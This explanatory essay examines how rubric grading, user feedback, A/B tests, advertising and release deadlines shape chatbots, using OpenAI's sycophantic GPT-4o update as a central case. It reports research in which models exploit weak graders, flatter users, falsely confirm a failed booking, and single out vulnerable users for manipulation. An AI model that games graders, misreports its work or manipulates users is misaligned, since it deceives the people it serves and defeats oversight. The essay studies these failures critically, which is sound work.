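| Says ibuprofen can make the tablets less effective | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mentions the risk to the kidneys | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tells her to stop taking the tablets | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward | | 20/20 = 1.00 | 17/20 = 0.85 |

Both answers avoid the dangerous advice described in the last criterion, so each earns four points. The rubric has no criterion for B's suggestion to ask a pharmacist, so the suggestion earns nothing and training favours A. If the rubric's author adds a five-point criterion for telling the user to verify the answer, B's reward becomes 22/25, or 0.88, and A's falls to 0.80.

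However, a model can easily satisfy the new criterion by adding the same sentence about consulting a professional to every answer, which would return A to full marks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of criteria that check for safety advice. A user who reads the same warning under every answer can't tell which answers need checking, so the warning does little to make her trust more warranted.

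### What data suppliers sell

Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and similar companies recruit the people who write these rubrics and rate these answers. Suppliers also build simulated workplaces, in which an agent practises on copies of ordinary office software and a program checks the result. For example, the task might be to refund a customer, and the program might check only whether the refund appears in a database. An agent that made the refund but gave the customer a false explanation for the delay would get full marks.

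Pay varies widely. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelance journalist in California who rated chatbot replies against a rubric for Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI. She earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects and valued being able to choose her hours. The reviewers on Project Lily reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. Google uses thousands of raters employed by the contractor GlobalLogic. One told the Guardian that she had to complete dozens of tasks a day in ten minutes each, and that the pressure gave her panic attacks, according to a passage quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The newspaper spoke to only ten current and former employees, so her experience may not be typical.

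Ten minutes can be enough to rate a short answer, but a careful rater might need an hour for a long one about a tax return or a cancer treatment. A supplier that delivers finished tasks has a reason to keep the time limit short, and a rater who has run out of time will tend to judge what she can see quickly, such as clarity and tone.

Suppliers also need to check the raters. Agreement between raters is a convenient measure because a supplier can calculate it without knowing which answer is right, but it can count against the best raters. Suppose three raters each independently have a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error. When one of them notices it, there is a 49% chance ($0.7^2$) that both of the others missed it, which makes her look unreliable. A supplier can reduce this problem by mixing in tasks that experts have already settled, but this costs extra.

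Developers have a further reason to buy tasks that current models find difficult. The training method that Mahmoud and colleagues used generates several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest of the group. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. When a model passes a pass-or-fail task with probability $p$, two of its answers get different results with probability

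$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 50% for a task the model passes half the time and only 9.5% for one it passes 95% of the time, so the easier task is worth far less to the developer.

A model can also fail because the instructions are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, so a supplier that is paid only for difficulty can profit from its own mistakes. A flawed grader can also make a task look too easy to be worth buying, which is harder to notice. For example, a grader might give full marks to any polite reply to a lonely person, even if the replies do nothing for the person's loneliness.

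### How models exploit graders

Graders make mistakes, and training rewards a model for exploiting them. Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, trained a small open model on medical and science questions and compared two graders, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had a panel of three leading models judge the answers that had earned new rubric points. The table shows the share of new points, by weight, that all three models rejected.

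| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The graders' most common mistake was giving credit to an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the cheaper one made about seven times as many.

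With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the reward for medical answers kept rising almost to the end of training, but the trained model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer that watched only the reward would have missed this decline. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end. Stronger graders cost more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

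Even an accurate grader can only apply the rubric it is given. In the medical run with the stronger grader, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness than the original model's, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

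Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned errors and other things to avoid. Listing every way an answer could mislead someone is much harder than listing what a good answer should contain. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

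The experiment has limits. The judges were language models, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The researchers had the resources for only one training run in each setting, and their evidence about the rubrics' weights is only correlational. The rubrics came from a separate project that generated them automatically, and professionals might write better ones. HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, are less lopsided, but about 76% of their weight still rewards an answer for containing something.

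Much more capable systems also pay attention to how people score them. In August 2026, METR concluded that OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a grader known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them and to test detection methods. Yang and colleagues leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to learn to exploit the grader on any one criterion. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. This method cannot help with advice the rubric never included, such as asking a pharmacist. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead aims to repair faulty rubrics before training begins, when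 adding a missing criterion still takes little work.

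## Growth teams, user feedback and A/B tests

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, but users also judge the answers to their own by clicking thumbs up or down, picking one of two answers or coming back the next day. A popular chatbot collects millions of these reactions at almost no cost. The people who study them usually work in a growth team, whose job is to get more people to use a product more often. The team's main tool is the A/B test.

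### How an A/B test decides a release

The simplest A/B test randomly assigns users to two groups. Group A keeps the current model and group B gets the candidate. Apart from the model, the groups should differ only by chance, so if the difference in their behaviour is larger than chance can explain, the model caused it.

In an invented example, each group has 100,000 people. Within a week, 60.0% of group A and 60.8% of group B come back. To find out whether luck could explain the gap, an analyst calculates

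$$z = \frac{p_B - p_A}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \dfrac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares who came back and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce. Here it is 0.22 percentage points, so $z$ is about 3.7. Analysts usually accept a difference as real when $z$ is above 1.96, because luck produces a gap that large, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. The candidate wins, and unless somebody objects, the company gives it to everyone.

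The same calculation works for any behaviour the company records. The company could compare ratings, messages sent or money earned. A candidate might win on one and lose on another, so somebody has to decide which comparison counts, preferably before seeing the results. Somebody also decides how long the test runs. Most last days or weeks, so a harm that takes six months to develop won't appear in the results.

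### Better figures from a broken search engine

A poorly chosen measure can make a worse product look better. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a fault that gave some users very poor search results during an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The faulty version looked like an improvement when judged by searches or revenue. Those users made more searches than everyone else because they had to search again to find what they wanted, and Microsoft earned more from them because they clicked on more advertisements, which were now better than the results.

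To choose a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the total number of searches into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{searches}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{searches}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}$$

A session is one continuous stretch of searching. The experimenters fix the number of users in each group, so the change they are testing can affect only searches per session and sessions per user. Someone who finds an answer quickly needs fewer searches per session, but someone who is happy with the search engine starts more sessions by returning with new questions. Kohavi and colleagues therefore preferred sessions per user as the measure of success. The table illustrates their reasoning with invented figures.

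| Version (invented figures) | Sessions per user | Searches per session | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Faulty | 9.8 | 2.5 | 24.5 |

Total searches rise by more than a fifth, but sessions per user fall slightly, which is the first sign that people are giving up on the product.

For a chatbot, the number of messages has the same flaw as the number of searches. The nearest equivalent to sessions per user is the number of days a week a person comes back. A growth team that tracks this figure, as Bing's experience suggests it should, would probably notice if its chatbot became worse at answering questions. But return visits are a less reliable sign of usefulness for a chatbot than for a search engine, because people may also come back to a chatbot for company or praise.

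### Fifteen users in ten thousand

An A/B test compares averages, and an average can stay the same or even rise while a few people come to serious harm. Some of the best figures on how many people may be affected come from OpenAI, whose safety staff analysed a sample of ChatGPT conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing a company blog post, report that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. That is about 7 and 15 people in every 10,000 weekly users, or 560,000 and 1.2 million of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

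If a new version upset all 15 of the attached users so much that they left, the return rate in a group of 10,000 would fall by 0.15 percentage points. If about 60% of users normally return, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is 0.7 points, so the company could not distinguish this fall from chance. To detect it reliably, the company would need about 1.7 million people in each group.

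The return rate might also rise when users are doing worse. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. Those with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a growth team that judged satisfaction by return rate would count these people among the product's most satisfied users.

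Counting the harm directly would make it much easier to find. Suppose a new version doubled the number of users with possible signs of mania or psychosis from 7 to 14 in every 10,000. About 34,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the increase, which is a small test for a product of ChatGPT's size. The software that flags such conversations makes mistakes, and a flag is not a diagnosis, so a real test would need more people. But OpenAI could not have run such a test in the spring of 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

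OpenAI's percentages may also understate how many people are at risk. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that validation from a chatbot is most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who make up 5% to 15% of the population according to some studies. That would be 500 to 1,500 of the 10,000 users. Most of them will never have a crisis, but a test that counts only people already in crisis won't show how a new version affects the other people prone to delusions.

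### How OpenAI came to count visits

OpenAI's staff once judged their work mainly by whether their demonstrations impressed people. That began to change in early 2023, when the company hired an audience measurement firm to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said this in an interview with Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He recalled that the decision was controversial and that colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

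The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also began to train its models on users' choices between two ChatGPT answers, a method staff called LUPO. In principle, these choices can go into the same kind of reward model as paid raters' comparisons. Users know their own problems better than a rater could, and they don't have to be paid. But they have no instructions to check facts, and any flattery in the answers is aimed at them.

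Users' reactions, which were used in training, and users' behaviour in tests both favoured the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Engineers had made many versions with slightly different training. OpenAI tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on users in A/B tests, and one that staff called HH stood out. OpenAI and the *New York Times* have each published an account of what happened next, with the newspaper's drawn largely from employees. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ in emphasis.

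| Point | OpenAI's account | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily, four employees said |
| Testers' objection | The model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some testers worried about tone and style | HH was too eager to prolong the conversation and to praise the user, said a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone |
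| Fault in training | Several changes, including a new signal from thumbs ratings, together weakened the main reward signal | Training gave too much weight to conversations that users had liked |

OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements can be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. In that case, the review was partly at fault because it gave testers no way to record a concern as a test result.

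The A/B test measured return visits, much as Kohavi and colleagues had recommended for search, but the wrong model still won. HH was better than its rivals at bringing people back, partly because it flattered them.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Its most vocal users complained at once. One of them mockingly asked the model about opening a café for soggy cereal, and it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither account reports that average ratings fell after the release, so the people who complained may have been a minority whose judgement was better than the average.

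The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. After the HH release, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Company leaders had also started receiving strange emails in March, before HH existed, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. A newspaper's search can't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway.

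In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with users who tire of flattery, as OpenAI's critics did within two days, but less with those who don't. Someone who relies on a chatbot's praise may report being satisfied for months, and if OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction by whether people return, HH would again do well.

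### Code orange and code red

In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. The new model validated users less and challenged delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

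Turley responded to this in October with a message to staff that set the target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users.

A company can raise daily active users by finding new people or by getting the same people to come more often. Suppose the average user opens ChatGPT on four days a week. If one user in five adds a fifth day, the number of people on an average day rises by 5% with no new users. The extra day might come from a parent who has discovered that the chatbot can explain algebra homework or from someone who already spends too long with it, and both would count equally toward a product team's target.

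In December Altman declared a more serious alert, a "code red", as Google's models caught up with OpenAI's. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that he told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to assessments by professionals. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, publicly described the aim that month as faster improvement in certain areas of the models.

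Schechner and colleagues write that the shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic but had also greatly increased engagement, which OpenAI's staff could see on internal dashboards of daily users. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. He may have been right, since by then OpenAI had tests for sycophancy, which it lacked in April, and a default model that outside experts considered safer. But a test for sycophancy detects the kinds of flattery its designers thought of, and training on users' reactions can teach a model to please them in other ways.

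### Experiments on training for user feedback

Researchers had studied this kind of training before the April update. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine and colleagues (2023) worked with Chai, an app where people talk to chatbot companions. They trained a reward model to predict from past conversations whether a reply would keep the user talking. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, users had longer conversations and more of them returned to the app. A small company could therefore raise engagement with simple methods in 2023, but the experiment doesn't show whether users benefited, because conversation length was both the target and the main evidence of success.

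*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model learns to do when it is trained to get a thumbs-up from users. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked with simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

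They tried four situations, with about 128,000 different openings in total:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | To claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
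| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience afterwards | To leave out the risks |
| A user raises a political topic | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few cycles. In the booking case, the user couldn't see that the tool had failed, so a false confirmation got a better rating than the truth. Many people who use AI agents are in the same position, because they see only the agent's report of its work.

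At first, every simulated user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first situation with a mixture of users. Most had backgrounds that suggested they were independent, and rewarded sound advice. The others seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice.

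An invented example shows why this pays, and why an A/B test wouldn't prevent it.

| How the model answers (invented figures) | Thumbs-up from the 98% | Thumbs-up from the 2% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| With encouragement to everyone | 40% | 90% | 41.0% |
| With encouragement to the 2% only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The last model gets the best overall rating, so a company comparing it with the honest model would see a 1.2-point improvement and release it. Training also responds to each conversation, so two users in a hundred can shape how the model treats people like them even though they hardly affect the average. Random checks of the model's answers would mostly find good advice.

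The usual remedies did not work well. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training. This reduced the harm only slightly but raised the model's scores on safety tests, making it look safer than it was. They also used another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training. This helped more, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original.

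The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT behaves like this. Another language model played the users, and their backgrounds made their vulnerability more obvious than most people's would be. The researchers call their smoking example unrealistic because the harmful choice always turned out well for the user at first. The simulated ratings were the only reward in the experiment, whereas OpenAI combines user feedback with several other signals. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a small share of real users reward bad answers, which is a modest assumption given what happened in April 2025.

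Later experiments used real people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots that either took their side or did not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Thumbs-up ratings, head-to-head comparisons and return visits would therefore all have favoured the chatbot that made people less willing to repair their relationships. The extra trust was also unwarranted, because people trusted the chatbot more for agreeing with them, not for being more reliable.

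The study measured what people said they would do about a conflict, and one conversation can't show what happens to a friendship over a year. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between return visits and satisfaction with social life. Their experiment ran longer, for three weeks, but that is still short compared with how long some people have been talking to ChatGPT.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

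Altman's code red briefly delayed OpenAI's plans for advertising. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that the company began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Only people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, see the ads, but they make up the vast majority of users.

OpenAI's advertising business reached $100 million in annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, within two months, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced $1 billion at the end of August. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by late October, advertisements were running or about to start in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service. Annualised revenue reached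 $2 billion in November and $3 billion on Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping. Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, quotes the finance chief, Sarah Friar, warning that the $3 billion figure came from a single day's sales and would take time to become steady.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income, but in April the company told investors to expect $2.5 billion from it in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). The $1 billion run rate in August came to about $1 a year for each weekly user. To earn $100 billion from the 1.2 billion people who now use ChatGPT each week, OpenAI would need more than $80 from each. It can reach $100 billion with more users, higher prices or more advertisements per person.

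A subscriber pays the same amount however much she uses the product, and heavy use raises the company's computing costs, so the company has some reason to prefer that she get her answer and leave. Advertising weakens that reason because a longer conversation has room for more advertisements and, as Bing's broken results showed, a worse answer can earn more than a good one. OpenAI says it labels advertisements clearly, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let them influence what the chatbot writes. It could keep this promise and still use advertising income to choose between two models in an A/B test. The test would then favor the model that kept people talking, even though neither model mentioned a sponsor.

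However, OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. An advertiser will probably pay more to reach someone comparing boilers than someone who has been chatting for three hours about their day. If so, OpenAI earns most where the chatbot is useful. Advertising also pays for access for people who can't afford a subscription.

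In December 2026 OpenAI changed its main business measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to aim for "time-discounted revenue" as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* adds that this replaced the number of weekly users. Brockman said that if spending would bring in more users in one region but more expected revenue in another, OpenAI should prefer the second, all else being equal. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, says he called weekly users a proxy one step away from revenue. It also cites a source who says OpenAI still plans to increase their number.

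Time-discounted revenue adds up expected future income but counts later income for less:

$$V = \sum_{t} \frac{R_t}{(1+d)^t}$$

Here $R_t$ is the revenue expected in year $t$ and $d$ is the discount rate. At a hypothetical rate of 50% a year, $100 earned in two years counts as $44 today. Any company discounts the future to some extent, and this measure at least gives more weight to a customer who will stay for years than to one who will leave next month. But if flattery drives people away only after two years, a high discount rate makes the loss look small. Brockman also told staff that two years is an extremely long time in AI and that most projects should use shorter horizons, such as six months.

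The change was partly a response to weak sales. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* cites people familiar with the matter who put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. Brockman told staff to accept the pressures that make for a disciplined business and resist those that get in the way of OpenAI's mission, and said the company would keep safety and security part of everything it does. But his memo names revenue as the most important business metric, so a product team can tell whether it has increased revenue, while it will find it much harder to tell when it should have resisted commercial pressure.

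### What can be said for counting visits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". OpenAI argues that people return to what is useful, and this is probably true for most uses. People who ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or translate a letter can usually see whether it worked, and they will go elsewhere if it keeps failing. A company that ignored return visits would have to rely on its own staff's opinion of what helps people, and OpenAI's staff work in an unusual industry and mostly live in one part of one country.

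User feedback also reveals mistakes that nobody at the company would notice. OpenAI says thumbs ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If a traveller gives a thumbs-down after discovering a false booking at the airport, that rating is very useful as long as the company can connect it to the conversation that caused the mistake.

Adults may also want a warm assistant and know what they are choosing. OpenAI's employees were arguing about this by 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on one of OpenAI's models and many people fell in love with their chatbots. Some staff, including Gretchen Krueger, thought it too risky to let the app continue, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, but by late 2025 OpenAI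 had moved towards the view that adults should be free to choose, and it let customers pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

Letting people choose a model's tone addresses part of the objection to training on feedback. A woman who selects "friendly" knows that she has done so and can change it. But if training on millions of other people's ratings has made the default model friendlier, she may take its enthusiasm for her business plan as an opinion about the plan. Choice doesn't help someone whose judgement is at risk, such as a user who is becoming manic and finds the candid version unbearable.

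OpenAI also says that it no longer relies on users' reactions alone. After April 2025 it promised to give more weight to expert testers, to let volunteers try some models before release, and to block a launch based on human judgement even when the A/B test results look good. GPT-5 is some evidence that it meant this, because the company made its default chatbot less agreeable at the risk of losing users. In the October message, two months later, the company treated the loss of users as an emergency.

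Random assignment is the best way to find out how a model affects people, so the A/B test itself isn't the problem. OpenAI could use such tests to measure loneliness, sleep or quarrels at home as well as return visits. The company would have to survey users, wait months for the answers and perhaps hold back a model that did better on every other measure.

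## Release deadlines and which tests can stop a launch

Before a launch, a developer usually has a list of tests and a release date. A test is blocking if the developer has decided that failing it stops the release. The results of a non-blocking test go into a report or a discussion, and the launch goes ahead unless somebody with enough authority objects. To stop a launch by itself, a test has to be blocking and finish before the release date. A survey that takes months can change a release only if the company is prepared to wait for it.

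### An invented launch calendar

Suppose a company finishes training a chatbot on 1 September and has promised to launch it on 22 September.

| Test (invented) | Days needed | Result ready | Blocking? | Can it stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 2 | 3 September | Yes | Yes |
| Automated tests for help with cyberattacks | 5 | 6 September | Yes | Yes |
| Conversations with expert testers | 10 | 11 September | No | Only if a manager acts on them |
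| A/B test of return visits | 14 | 15 September | Yes | Yes |
| Survey of sleep and loneliness after eight weeks of use | 63 | 3 November | Yes | No |

The company may be sincere in calling the survey a blocking test, but the results arrive six weeks after the launch. The expert testers finish before the launch, but the company doesn't have to act on their objections. OpenAI's testers were in much the same position before the April 2025 update.

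If training overruns by ten days and the launch date doesn't change, the A/B test would end on 25 September, so the company has to shorten or skip it. The automated tests still fit. They also fit if the model fails a test and engineers have to retrain it, because a computer can repeat them within a week. The company probably won't repeat the A/B test after retraining, so its result will describe the earlier version of the model, which won't be released.

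Nobody in this example decided that loneliness matters less than benchmark scores. The company could partly solve the problem by surveying users of its current model and applying the lessons to the next one, as long as the two models behave alike.

### Shortened testing

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, the launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, but testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* adds that the company's leaders had set the date, and that staff received invitations to the launch party before testing began. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI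 crunched safety testing in one week* quotes a member of the preparedness team saying the company was rethinking its whole approach. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that the company had not cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of these reports shows that a longer test would have changed the result. The party invitations are better evidence of how leaders regarded the tests, because leaders who thought a test might well delay the launch would probably have waited to invite people.

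In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that some tests were given less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times also quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. It reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. OpenAI replied that those versions were basically identical to the final one.

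OpenAI also told the newspaper that automation had made its testing faster. When the online publication Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework, which describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, alongside slower expert reviews. The reply is partly fair, because a program can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. But developers can automate a test only for a harm that somebody already knows how to score. Whoever found GPT-4's dangerous capabilities in the second month of testing was presumably still working out what to look for.

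GPT-5.2 is a weaker case. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, shortly after Altman's "code red" memo, although some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it. That is different from asking for more safety tests, and the article doesn't say that OpenAI skipped any. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told journalists the model was not a direct result of the memo. That is plausible, because building such a model takes longer than a few weeks, but the memo could still have affected when OpenAI released it.

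OpenAI may look unusual because more of its employees talk to reporters than those of most rivals. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and would publish a report. Even if that was true, people outside Google could not know what it had tested or whether any of the tests could have stopped the launch.

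### Where release dates come from

Many release dates depend on a rival's plans. A company that launches second gets less attention, and some customers may already have signed with the first. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that Anthropic's stock market debut was days away. The timing could be a coincidence, since large AI companies now announce something almost every week.

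Conferences also create deadlines, because a company that has invited thousands of programmers wants something to show them. Investors create deadlines less directly. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it launched GPT-6.2, and a strong new model helps to justify a valuation that high.

Companies also commit to paying for computing power years in advance. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of 2025. A company with commitments that large needs its sales to grow very quickly, and it earns nothing from a model that is still in testing.

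A release deadline can keep a team from polishing a model for months after the improvements have stopped mattering to anyone, and it lets customers plan for the product.

### Why rivals may all test too little

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers to the players in the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. In an invented version, two developers share a market worth 10. If they launch together, each gets 5. If one launches first, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each can test for ten weeks or two. A developer that tests for two weeks causes accidents that make both lose 2 through lower public trust and stricter rules. The table shows one developer's payoff.

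| One developer's result (invented) | Rival tests for ten weeks | Rival tests for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| It tests for ten weeks | 5 | 0 |
| It tests for two weeks | 6 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer gains 1 by testing for two weeks. Its rival reasons in the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 5. More generally, if shorter testing adds $g$ to a developer's share of the market and the resulting accidents cost that developer $h$, it will cut its testing whenever

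$$g > h$$

The developer doesn't count the harm to its rival or to the public in this decision. A law that made developers pay for accidents would raise $h$. An agreement to test for ten weeks would also help, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Axios quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", as saying that survival depends on coordinating a slowdown. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work.

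In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. With a large lead, a developer can test for ten weeks and still launch first. Without one, Anthropic would lose customers by pausing, and a rival's less tested model would reach the public anyway. But developers feel the most pressure to skip tests when they are close together, so the new policy removes the promise when it would matter most. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first say so publicly.

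Developers sometimes delay a release voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and Amodei believes the delay had real commercial consequences.

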